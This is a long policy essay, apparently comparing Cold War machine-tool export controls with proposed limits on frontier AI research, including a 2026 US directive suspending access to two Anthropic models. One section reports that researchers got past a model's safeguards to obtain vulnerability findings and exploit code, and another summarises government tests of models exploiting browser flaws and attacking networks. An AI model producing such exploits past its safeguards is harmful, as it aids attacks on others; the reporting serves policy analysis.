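ASML's finance chief argues that tighter limits would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. That is probably true of the machines China is closest to copying, but the argument is much less persuasive for EUV, which took ASML 17 years and €6 billion to develop.

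### Machine tools for Russia

The United States, the EU, Japan and others have restricted sales of advanced machine tools to Russia since 2022, but China, a large supplier, has not joined these sanctions.

The Financial Times analysed Russian customs records and found that imports of Chinese numerically controlled machines rose from about $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. China's share of the total value rose from 12% before the invasion to 57%. In 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put China's share of all Russian machine-tool imports at about 70%.

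These figures measure spending and don't show how accurate the machines were. Sanctions tend to raise prices, so a tenfold rise in spending probably bought less than ten times as many machines. In July 2023, 43% of Russia's imports of these machines still came from countries other than China, and many of China's better machine tools use Japanese or German controllers. China could replace ordinary machines quickly, but precise ones were harder to replace. The sanctions made Russian production more expensive and less convenient but did not deprive arms factories of machine tools.

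### The June 2026 directive

The June order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence of how other countries react when one government imposes a limit unilaterally, although it concerned hacking rather than AI research.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched the two models, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to access them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

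The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reuters later obtained the letter, which warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

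The order reached far beyond that concern, applying equally to a nurse in Toronto and a hacker in Moscow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that one of the order's two legal grounds covers military intelligence in particular countries, while the other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

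On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The exemption covered only Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, so Mythos came back first, but only for a small group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department withdrew all the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

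Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped honest programmers more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release.

Foreign availability is the strongest objection to the order. Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the one piece of exploit code, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic is right, a foreign intelligence service could already get everything the order withheld from a Chinese company. However, Anthropic had good reason to play down the problem, and officials may have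 worried less about this technique than about what a better one would unlock.

### What the allies learned

Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. They think the danger to allies' cyber defence is mostly in the future, because most successful attacks still exploit basic security failings. The danger will grow if defenders come to rely on these models.

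Building a domestic alternative is difficult. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and the cost of staying at the frontier rises two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, share facilities with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

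*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes governments already moving this way. The European Commission had announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both plans must have been under way before June, so the cut-off strengthened an existing movement. RUSI also warns that restrictions could push countries towards Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

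Each time the US government cuts off its allies, they have more reason to pay for alternatives, and those alternatives weaken later American controls, including any limit on AI research. The allies may also see a proposal to slow AI research as another attempt to keep them dependent.

### How far behind the open models are

The most capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are mostly Chinese. The capability gap between them and the best closed American models limits how much any American rule can achieve alone, just as the quality of the best Swiss grinder would limit what an American ban on grinders could achieve.

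On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them within days. A week later the British and American governments' AI testing institutes reported how it compared with closed models at hacking. One test asked the models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Another simulated an attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski give these results:

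| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wanted, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The closed models were well ahead. But K3 finished the network attack once, so a complete intrusion into a weakly defended company no longer requires a closed model. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which gave those models an advantage they would not have with ordinary customers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

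The gap in hacking may differ from the gap in AI research, and a comparison from July is already old for this field. Companies in both countries may also have stronger models than they release. In their 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. At METR's latest doubling rate, a six-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. Six months is a reasonable working figure for testing the options, though the true gap could be several months shorter or longer.

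### A rule for American companies only

Congress could limit American companies without other countries' agreement, and for now the limit would cover most of the leading developers. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a six-month American lead would last six months under a limit that stopped American progress, or a year under one that halved its speed. Congress could make the rule lapse when the lead fell to three months, but at half speed that would happen after only six months.

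Chinese companies might slow down as well, because they learn from American papers, train on American models' answers and have fewer chips. But their models' weights would remain available to anyone who wanted to continue the forbidden research, including people in the United States.

An American rule is therefore best suited to preparation, because it would fail fairly quickly as a permanent limit on the world's AI research. Six months would be enough to install logging, test the approval process and find out which thresholds work. The rule would also show other governments that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies.

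### An allied group

A group modelled on CoCom could include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment and many of its chips, and Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. Such a group could stop an American company from moving its research to an allied country to escape a limit at home. It could also extend the American lead by closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment.

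The group would do nothing directly about Chinese open-weight models. If its members slowed their own research, they would still lose their lead, although tighter chip controls might delay that.

The allies would also want something in return. Washington could guarantee them access to American models as long as they applied the agreed rules, and let them vote before restricting it. CoCom's members stayed for decades partly because each kept control of its own licences and could object to the others' exceptions. The June directive and the MATCH Act offer the allies neither.

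### A US-China understanding

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the leading closed models and the companies that publish most of the best open ones. That makes it the smallest arrangement that could slow frontier AI development for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues think that, without wider enforcement, it would hold for perhaps a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up.

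The United States and China could begin with an agreement much narrower than a halt. Each government might promise to tell the other when its companies' research passes an agreed rate, to require human approval for the largest experiments, and to delay the release of weights for models that can do most AI research by themselves. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a modest precedent by agreeing that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise required little of either side and came with no inspections, so it is weak evidence about whether the two countries could agree on anything harder.

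No agreement could recall weights that are already public, including any copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. Their proposed treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible.

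The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's AI safety law applies. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

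The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary. They estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in just over four years, and the training limit would no longer stop it. A single discovery could reduce the computing needed much faster. By one estimate, the transformer reduced it sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

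Countries outside the treaty would face controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt its work. Scher and colleagues admit the treaty would give up the American lead, impose heavy costs on industry and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

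The treaty is better protected against new open-weight models than the other options are, because it would stop developers everywhere from training them. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and would already be over the limit. The rule on chips might also help with some existing models. When compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100s. Someone could still run it slowly by keeping some of the weights in ordinary computer memory, and many smaller models would fit easily.

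Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to stop AI before it could automate AI research, and they warned that later controls would have to cover running models as well as training them. That automation has already begun, which weakens the treaty. A new version would need rules for what existing models may do inside the monitored data centres, such as the internal research licence described earlier.

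### Would rivals cheat?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Governments could be even more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, because a secret project might produce a decisive lead and experiments are easier to hide than factories. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips. Chinese officials might also suspect that the United States wanted to preserve its advantage, especially if it kept tightening chip controls during the negotiations.

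Other agreements have fared better. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in less than four years, while inspectors from each side watched the other. The two countries did not trust each other, but each could check the other's compliance by counting missiles. Large data centres are also easy to count, but limits on small AI experiments would be harder to verify.

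Rival countries arguably share an interest in limits because a dangerous AI system would threaten the country that built it along with everyone else. A government that secretly raced towards superintelligence might build something it could not control, a risk that governments did not face when they cheated on missile treaties. Leaders who believe in this danger have a reason to comply even if nobody is watching.

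That belief can decide whether a government cheats. Suppose a government values a successful secret lead at 100, getting caught at −60, and a disaster at −1,000. It thinks the project would add a 1% risk of disaster, whether or not anyone discovered the project. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, cheating is worth 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, so the government cheats. If better inspections raise that chance to 60%, cheating is worth −6. If inspections stay the same but the government comes to believe the added risk of disaster is 3%, cheating is worth −10.

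The numbers are invented, and a government that expects its rival to cheat may cheat too for fear of falling behind. But evidence about the danger could help an agreement as much as better inspections could. The United States and China could share some of that evidence, such as results from tests in which models escape their controls, without first agreeing to limit anything. Sharing it might also reveal how the models work, so each government would have to decide how much of its companies' know-how to show the other.

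## Counting the cost to industry and research

Before a government agrees to limit AI research, its companies and scientists will want to know what they would lose. The machine-tool controls offer less guidance than they should, because for decades nobody measured their costs. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987), the US Commerce Department had never analysed what the controls cost the economy. Companies complained about lost sales but kept no statistics on them, partly because customers who chose a German supplier rarely explained why.

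### What American controls cost in 1985

The panel that wrote the assessment hired a consultant, William Finan, to make a first estimate. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the cost for 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs.

Finan started with an accidental experiment involving analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify and measure substances. In April 1984 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for about half the controlled types. Eight months later it restored controls on many of them because they contained microprocessors. An analysis for the panel, which allowed for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, found that the relaxation raised American exports of these instruments by about 7% and that the reversal then left them 12% below what they would otherwise have been. Finan took 10% as the typical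 loss on individually licensed sales to other CoCom countries and adjusted it for other buyers and types of licence.

| Cost in 1985 | Estimate | How Finan reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | $5.9 billion | The 10% rate, raised or lowered by destination and type of licence |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | $1.4 billion | An assumption that American companies could have won 10% of the unlicensed goods that Western Europe and Japan sold there |
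| Paperwork | $0.5 billion | A survey of exporters |
| Less research and development | $0.5 billion | The usual share of revenue that high-technology companies spend on research |
| Refused licences | $0.5 billion | The value of the refused sales |
| Lost profits | $0.5 billion | An average profit margin on lost sales, including those of foreign subsidiaries |

The job figure comes from multiplying the $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion.

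This is a rough estimate, as Finan acknowledged. Most of it depends on how buyers of one kind of product behaved over about 18 months. It also counts some money twice, because the value of a lost sale already includes the profit on it.

The Congressional Research Service (2000) pointed out that the true cost of export controls is usually only a fraction of the lost sales. If a factory loses a $1 million export order, its workers and steel can usually make something else. If they make something worth $900,000, the country has lost $100,000. The Service put the annual cost in the late 1990s at between $500 million and $14 billion, a range too wide to be much use.

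Other omissions make Finan's figure too low. He left out small companies that never tried to export because the rules were too complicated, and the loss of customers over many years. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* quotes the panel as saying it "repeatedly" heard in Europe that companies were switching to non-U.S. suppliers.

Finan compared the American system with a world in which every CoCom member applied the same rules, rather than with free trade. The $9.3 billion is therefore the cost of being stricter and slower than the allies, and it leaves out most of the cost of the shared controls.

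Much of that extra strictness had little to do with Soviet weapons. Finan estimated that 94% of licensed trade was in goods below the highest level of military importance, and 97% of it went to Western countries. The panel described one American company that waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because it contained processors and disk drives made by the million in several countries. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar machines to the Soviet bloc.

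### What the refusals were worth

The Pentagon had tried to estimate the benefits of export controls in 1985. Its experts looked through about 2,000 applications for sales directly to the Soviet bloc, most of which officials had refused in 1983 and 1984, and picked out 79 that involved important military technology. They estimated that if the United States had approved those sales and Soviet industry had made good use of the technology, the Soviet Union would have saved $6.6–13.3 billion over 13 years, and NATO countries would have had to spend another $7.3–14.6 billion to keep up.

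The panel doubted these figures. The experts had not checked whether the Soviet Union could buy or steal the same technology elsewhere, or whether its factories could use it. They had also assumed that a refusal in 1984 would still keep the technology out of Soviet hands years later. The panel asked the Pentagon for the underlying data but never received it. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated a much larger claim, that Soviet acquisitions cost the West $20–50 billion a year, but the panel found no support for it in the Pentagon's text.

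The comparison between the two estimates depends heavily on how the savings are counted. NATO's estimated savings of $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year are far smaller than the estimated annual cost of $9.3 billion. But those savings came from a single batch of refusals, and each later batch would have brought its own. Over the full 13 years, the savings from one batch are about the same size as one year's cost.

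The two estimates concern different controls, so neither comparison is sound. Other CoCom members were also supposed to refuse the most sensitive sales to the Soviet bloc, so the United States would have refused most of those 79 applications even under Finan's harmonised system. In principle, the United States could have kept nearly all the benefit in the Pentagon's estimate while avoiding most of the cost in Finan's. The panel likewise thought a common system could control technology better and cost American companies less.

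Some effects cannot be measured in money. A company that loses export revenue may do less of the research that the armed forces later depend on, and a quarrel over re-exports may make an ally less helpful on other matters. The panel concluded that a strictly numerical comparison was not feasible, and it did not base its recommendations on Finan's estimate. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw the controls, still denounced the report and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

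### The decline of American machine tools

Annual estimates like these would miss most of the damage if controls had destroyed an important industry. American machine-tool manufacturers are the obvious case to examine. Their output fell from $5.1 billion in 1981 to $3.6 billion in 1982, when Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer. By the end of that year, American factories were using only 36% of their capacity. Manufacturers also complained that other CoCom members allowed sales to the Soviet bloc that Washington would have stopped.

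But American companies lost market share mostly at home, where they didn't need export licences. *Competitive Assessment of the U.S. Metalworking Machine Tool Industry* (West, Fravel and colleagues, 1983), an investigation of the decline for the US International Trade Commission, reports that imports rose from 17% of American purchases in 1977 to nearly 30% in 1982, and that Japan's share of those imports rose from 26% to 41%. A recession also hurt manufacturers everywhere in 1982.

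American buyers told the commission they were choosing foreign manufacturers for standard models, such as ordinary computer-controlled lathes, because they thought those manufacturers offered better quality and service and delivered sooner. Foreign machines were also cheaper. The average American computer-controlled lathe sold for about $93,000 more than the average import, though some of that gap may reflect differences in size and type.

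Japanese manufacturers had concentrated on making standard machines in large numbers. Their output per worker rose from $36,000 in 1977 to $114,000 in 1981, while American output per worker rose from $29,000 to $53,000. They could also borrow far more. Japanese companies' debts were typically 1.5 to 5.5 times their equity, while American companies' debts were usually less than half their equity, because few banks wanted to lend to small firms in such a cyclical business. The Japanese government had supported the industry for more than 20 years, and exchange rates also favoured foreign producers.

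American companies remained strongest in highly specialised machines, such as those for aircraft parts. These were the machines a Soviet arms factory would most have wanted, so if export controls had been the main cause of the decline, specialised manufacturers should have suffered more than those making ordinary lathes.

The industry also exported too little for controls to explain the collapse. Exports were only 16–19% of American output between 1977 and 1982, compared with 63–69% in West Germany. Without controls, American companies might have sold about a third of their exports to communist countries, as West German companies did. This would have added at most about $310 million to their 1982 exports of $623 million, assuming they had sold nothing there before. That is about 9% of the industry's output, but less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion that Americans spent on imported machines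 that year.

A 1983 government assessment, later released by the CIA, similarly found that export controls were "not a significant detriment" to the industry's ability to preserve or expand capacity. Officials had investigated some of the complaints about other CoCom members but could not confirm them.

To reach this finding, the officials asked whether the industry could make enough machines for a three-year global war, not whether it had lost customers. A company can lose a profitable order from Poland and still have plenty of idle capacity for tank parts. Part of the evidence came from the Commerce Department office that ran the controls. Finan listed machine tools among the industries that suffered most of the competitive harm. American manufacturers probably lost some sales and goodwill because of the controls, but the evidence does not support the claim that controls ruined the industry.

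In March 1983 the manufacturers' trade association asked for import quotas on national security grounds. Three years later, the president decided to seek agreements under which foreign suppliers would limit their own sales (Reagan Library, 1986). The White House's *NSDD 226* names Taiwan, West Germany, Japan and Switzerland. The law the manufacturers used deals only with imports, so their petition does not prove that they were content with the export controls.

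### RAND's warning about AI and drones

In February 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a report on export controls for AI and drones. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), RAND found that the United States no longer has a monopoly in these technologies. Overly strict controls could therefore hollow out American industry and push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. A longer summary, written by ChatGPT and published by Pascal in *RAND's message is bracing*, calls the worst case a "death spiral".

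The controls would first reduce American companies' sales. Foreign customers would replace American parts with others, and some American companies would move production abroad. Foreign competitors would then have more money for research and American companies would have less, so the American lead would shrink and eventually disappear, partly because of the controls meant to protect it.

The claim that controls reduce sales is well supported, because exports of analytic instruments fell within a year of the new controls. There is less evidence from the Cold War that lost sales then led to large cuts in research. Finan estimated that they reduced research spending in the five main high-technology industries by only 1–2%. A loss of that size every year would matter, but the harm would build slowly rather than spiral. It could build much faster if foreign suppliers were already almost as good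 and customers could switch easily.

American officials apparently decided that drones had reached that point. In August 2026 the Commerce Department eased export controls on commercial drones because it had concluded that some of the rules hurt American competitiveness and did little for security, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* adds that foreign companies now sell some of the items the old rules treated as sensitive. The White House announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones the same day the controls were eased. The government was also worried about competition at home, as it had been with machine tools in 1986.

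Unlike export controls, a limit on research inside American AI companies would not stop them from selling products they already had. It would hurt their business later, if it delayed their next models and customers moved to better foreign ones. With a lead of about six months over foreign competitors, American companies could start losing customers soon after a six-month pause.

### The cost to open science

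Officials in the early 1980s also worried about what Soviet scientists could learn from American research. In August 1982 the Pentagon objected to unclassified papers at an engineering conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them at short notice. Finan's table does not include this loss. He listed restrictions on technical data and on foreign scientists among the costs he could not estimate, and nobody can count the experiments researchers would have tried if they had heard those talks.

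That year a National Academies panel under the physicist Dale Corson examined how export controls were affecting basic research. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), the report of a later Academies panel, its chairman Lew Allen credits Corson's work with leading to a government policy that protected the flow of scientific findings. President Reagan set out that policy in directive NSDD-189 in September 1985.

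The directive concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The government was to leave this research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required secrecy, officials had to classify the work rather than just discourage people from talking about it. A professor's published experiments on how steel behaves under a cutter count as fundamental research, but a manufacturer's secret work on the best cutter settings for its own grinder does not.

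Even after the exemption, the Pentagon was moving by 1987 to restrict unclassified data from research it had paid for, if the subject appeared on an 800-page list of militarily critical technologies. Officials were also preparing a new kind of secrecy order for patents, and the Pentagon was considering licences for sharing certain technical data even with allied countries. Allen's panel accepted that Soviet readers would learn something from open research, but thought the risk was worth taking because American scientists work faster when they can read about one another's results, including failed ideas.

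A similar exemption for research meant for publication would let universities carry on, since they publish most of what they find, while still limiting frontier AI companies that keep their training methods secret. But it would leave a large gap, because many of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett studied needed little hardware. It would also encourage companies to avoid the limit by promising to publish their results, which could give everyone access to a dangerous method. A better exemption would depend on the scale of an experiment as well as on whether anyone planned to publish it.

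### What a limit on AI research could cost

The most serious harm from these limits may be delayed medicine. Better AI models could help scientists find new drugs sooner, and people who are ill now cannot wait for the limits to end. But a six-month delay in AI may delay a drug by less than that. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and then six years of trials, and a new AI model would halve the remaining laboratory time. If the model arrives six months late, scientists can work at the old speed until then, so the laboratory stage takes two years and three months instead of two years, and patients wait three months longer. Similar delays could affect other benefits, such as cheaper energy or better software.

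A limit could also slow the research that makes AI safer. In the open-ended safety study described earlier, Anthropic's models did far better than two human researchers. If a rule stopped companies from using AI in that way, they would have more time to solve safety problems but less help. Exempting safety research would preserve some of this work, though companies might mislabel other research as safety work.

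A limit might also benefit less careful developers. Companies that obey it would slow down, while those that hide their research or work in countries without a limit would not. If a less careful developer reached a dangerous capability first as a result, the limit would have put the riskiest systems under that developer's control. This is much less of a concern if the limit is short or covers all the leading companies.

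Exemptions could concentrate power. A company or government agency with permission to automate its research would keep improving while its competitors waited, and officials could grant permission to reward a favourite. Even a fair licensing system tends to favour large companies. In the 1987 panel's survey, small exporters were two and a half times as likely as large ones to have a licence refused, and their applications for sales to friendly countries took 25% longer. An AI company with 5,000 employees could spare ten people to handle licences, but in a laboratory of 50 that would be a fifth of the staff.

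Customers would also face uncertainty. A hospital that builds its records system around an AI model needs to know that the model will still work next month, and the backlash against Claude Fable 5's hidden limit showed how much users dislike not knowing. American exporters had the same problem in 1985, when the Commerce Department required foreign distributors of controlled American goods to keep special records and accept audits. Within a year, exporters who answered the panel's survey had lost 32% of their approved distributors, and about 40% of those losses were due to the cost of complying or a refusal to comply. The new rules therefore drove away about one distributor in eight, although many kept buying American goods under other licences.

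The Institute for Progress argues that a company under pacing could offset some of the cost by moving chips and staff into applications and safety work. It could run existing models for hospitals, drug companies and other customers on much of the compute it took out of capabilities research. For the first few months, people might benefit more from AI than they would have without a limit.

Shifting resources from building new models to using existing ones works better for chips than for people. A chip used to train models can usually run them too, but an expert in training methods may know nothing about cancer. Companies will also prefer the most profitable applications, which may not be the ones that save the most lives. More use of today's models cannot fully replace a later model that could have solved a harder problem, so the longer a limit lasts, the less of the loss this shift can make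 up.

### Six months of benefits against a lower risk

A rough calculation shows how these losses compare with the benefit of the limit. Suppose better AI would eventually allow medicine to prevent 2 million deaths a year, and a limit delays this by six months. The delay results in 1 million deaths that medicine would have prevented. Suppose also that AI has a 3% chance of causing a disaster that kills 200 million people, and the limit reduces that chance to 2%. This saves 2 million lives on average, or 1 million after subtracting the deaths from the delay.

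In general, the limit is worth its cost if:

reduction in the chance of disaster × deaths in the disaster > length of the delay in years × deaths prevented per year

With these numbers, the limit must reduce the chance of disaster by half a percentage point to break even. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Lives lost to the delay | Lives saved by the lower risk, on average | Net lives saved |
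|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| AI would prevent 3 million deaths a year | 1.5 million | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Wider use of existing models halves the delay in medicine | 0.5 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| The disaster would kill 50 million people | 1 million | 0.5 million | −0.5 million |
| The limit reduces the chance by only 0.1 points | 1 million | 0.2 million | −0.8 million |
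| A less careful developer takes the lead, and the chance rises by 1 point | 1 million | −2 million | −3 million |

All these numbers are invented, and the calculation counts only lives. Still, the medical benefit would have to double to cancel the gain in the original example. The size of the disaster matters more. If the disaster could kill all 8 billion people alive, a limit would be worth a six-month delay even if it reduced the chance of disaster by only about 1 in 8,000.

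The result depends mainly on how the limit changes the chance of disaster, which it could lower, leave unchanged or raise. If the chance stays the same, the limit results in a million deaths, however terrible the disaster would be. If the limit raises the chance, it does more harm the larger the disaster would be.

A delay reduces the risk only if people use the time for work such as testing models, fixing security or learning to detect deception. If a company builds the same system with the same safeguards six months later, the risk is still 3%. In the original example, the work would have to remove a third of the risk in six months, though a sixth would be enough to break even.

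## Judging whether a control has worked

A control is worth only as much as the difference it makes to what a rival achieves. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because a government can see what the rival achieved under the control but not what the rival would have achieved without it.

Suppose a Soviet factory would have bought a precision mill in year five, but an embargo keeps it from getting one until year eight. The embargo delayed the purchase by three years, but if nobody at the factory could have run the mill before year seven, it delayed the factory's use of the mill by only one year. If the factory could have made the same parts on older machines with more handwork, the embargo only raised its costs.

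Analysts can also study leaks by looking for what changed after a sensitive machine reached the other side. If little changed, the sale did little harm, so blocking it would have achieved little. Americans argued for years about two such sales of machine tools.

### Whether the Toshiba mills silenced Soviet submarines

In 1987 American officials blamed the illegal Toshiba-Kongsberg sale for a sudden loss of their advantage in submarine warfare. A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*) that a secret intelligence assessment put the Soviet gain in propeller development at seven to ten years, and the cost to the United States of making up for it at $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years. Other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London.

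The dates fit this account badly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | The quiet Victor III submarine surprises the US Navy |
| About 1980 | Soviet submarines become noticeably quieter, according to the Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki |
| 1983 to mid-1984 | Toshiba's nine-axis mills arrive in Leningrad |
| By mid-1984 | The Soviet navy has launched its newest attack submarines, the Sierra and Akula classes |
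| Autumn 1984 | Technicians finish installing and testing the mills |

The date for the Victor III comes from National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy*, a popular article and not a strong source. But *The Third Battle*, Cote's history published by the Naval War College, also starts its period of "acoustic parity" in 1980. The autumn 1984 date comes from Kumagai, who worked for the trading company in Moscow and interpreted for the Toshiba technicians. The naval analyst Norman Polmar told The Christian Science Monitor it was "highly unlikely" that the mills had helped to quiet the Sierra and Akula.

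The timing does not fully settle whether the mills made Soviet submarines quieter. According to King's College London, two of the mills were in place by December 1983, a few months before the Akula's launch. A navy can also fit a new propeller to an old submarine, so the mills could have improved boats already at sea. An American government source told the Los Angeles Times, in *Toshiba* (1987), that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". But by March 1988 the newspaper was reporting that American authorities had contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

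Soviet submarines could have become quieter for many other reasons. Polmar pointed out that Soviet engineers had put engines on mountings that absorb vibration and reduced the noise of cooling pumps and of water flowing past the hull. These changes didn't require a propeller mill. The Walker spy ring had shown Moscow how much its submarines' noise gave away, and The National Interest's *The Victor III Class Submarine* says that Soviet designers used information from the ring to build the Victor III. French milling machines were also in Leningrad before Toshiba's. The managing director of the French group that owned their manufacturer said that any irregular sale must have involved machines delivered in the 1970s. Deliveries in that decade would fit the timing of the quieting better than Toshiba's do.

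Nobody is sure whether the mills cut submarine propellers. Kumagai said two of the nine-axis mills went to the Baltic shipyard, which built only surface ships. He believed the other two went to a neighbouring yard that built submarines, where Soviet technicians repeated each night what they had watched the Japanese do during the day. In other accounts, all four went to the Baltic yard.

The mills therefore probably did not cause the first big improvement. Polmar still expected them to cause "lots of problems" in the long run, because Soviet yards could now make good propellers faster and more cheaply. That harm is real, but much smaller than the largest estimates imply. If the United States had to spend $30 billion to cope with quieter submarines, and the mills accounted for a tenth of the quieting, selling the mills cost it $3 billion.

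### The Bryant grinders

The other disputed sale was legal. In August 1972 the US Commerce Department let the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont sell the Soviet Union 168 machines for grinding the grooves of miniature ball bearings. These bearings are used in civilian aircraft and instruments, and in the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Critics said it could not have put those missiles into production without the American grinders.

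*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, reexamined the case. American intelligence agencies had concluded that the grinders arrived too late to fill a crucial gap in developing the missiles. The Soviet Union already had similar machines from other countries. Bryant's grinders were also no longer the most precise on the market, since some American companies were using Japanese machines.

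The critics had a better argument about quantity. An official of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1976 that the Soviet Union had flown reasonably good gyroscopes before the sale, but that supplying even one missile programme would take the full capacity of a fairly large national industry. Soviet workers had been finishing the bearings largely by hand and throwing many away. Better grinders could have raised output without improving the best bearings at all. (Americans threw many away too. The same official said that about nine in ten sets failed to meet the standard for missiles.)

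Gustafson also looked at the Soviet effort to develop its own grinders. Soviet planners decided to try in 1971, before Washington approved the sale, and chose the Il'ich factory in Leningrad, where an earlier attempt had failed. By about 1974 the factory had showed a visiting commission six machines: two Bryants, two exact copies of them and two Soviet designs. All six passed the test. Workers built ten machines by hand in 1975 and 1976. Output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979, and Soviet sources reported that the country no longer needed imports.

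These figures come from Soviet newspapers, which had reason to overstate Soviet progress. If they are roughly right, refusing the Bryant licence could have denied the Soviet Union good grinders for about six years at most, and probably for much less, because it could buy them from other countries. The exact copies make this estimate less certain, because if the Leningrad engineers learned a lot from taking Bryants apart, a refusal might also have slowed the Soviet design. However, they may have used machines bought earlier.

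Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that the sale "likely" helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. Gustafson thought that foreign grinders in general might have helped Soviet missile builders somewhat, but that the Bryants came too late. His account is more persuasive because he considers the dates and the alternatives. It leaves open whether the Bryants helped produce more missiles, which would have mattered even if each missile was no more accurate.

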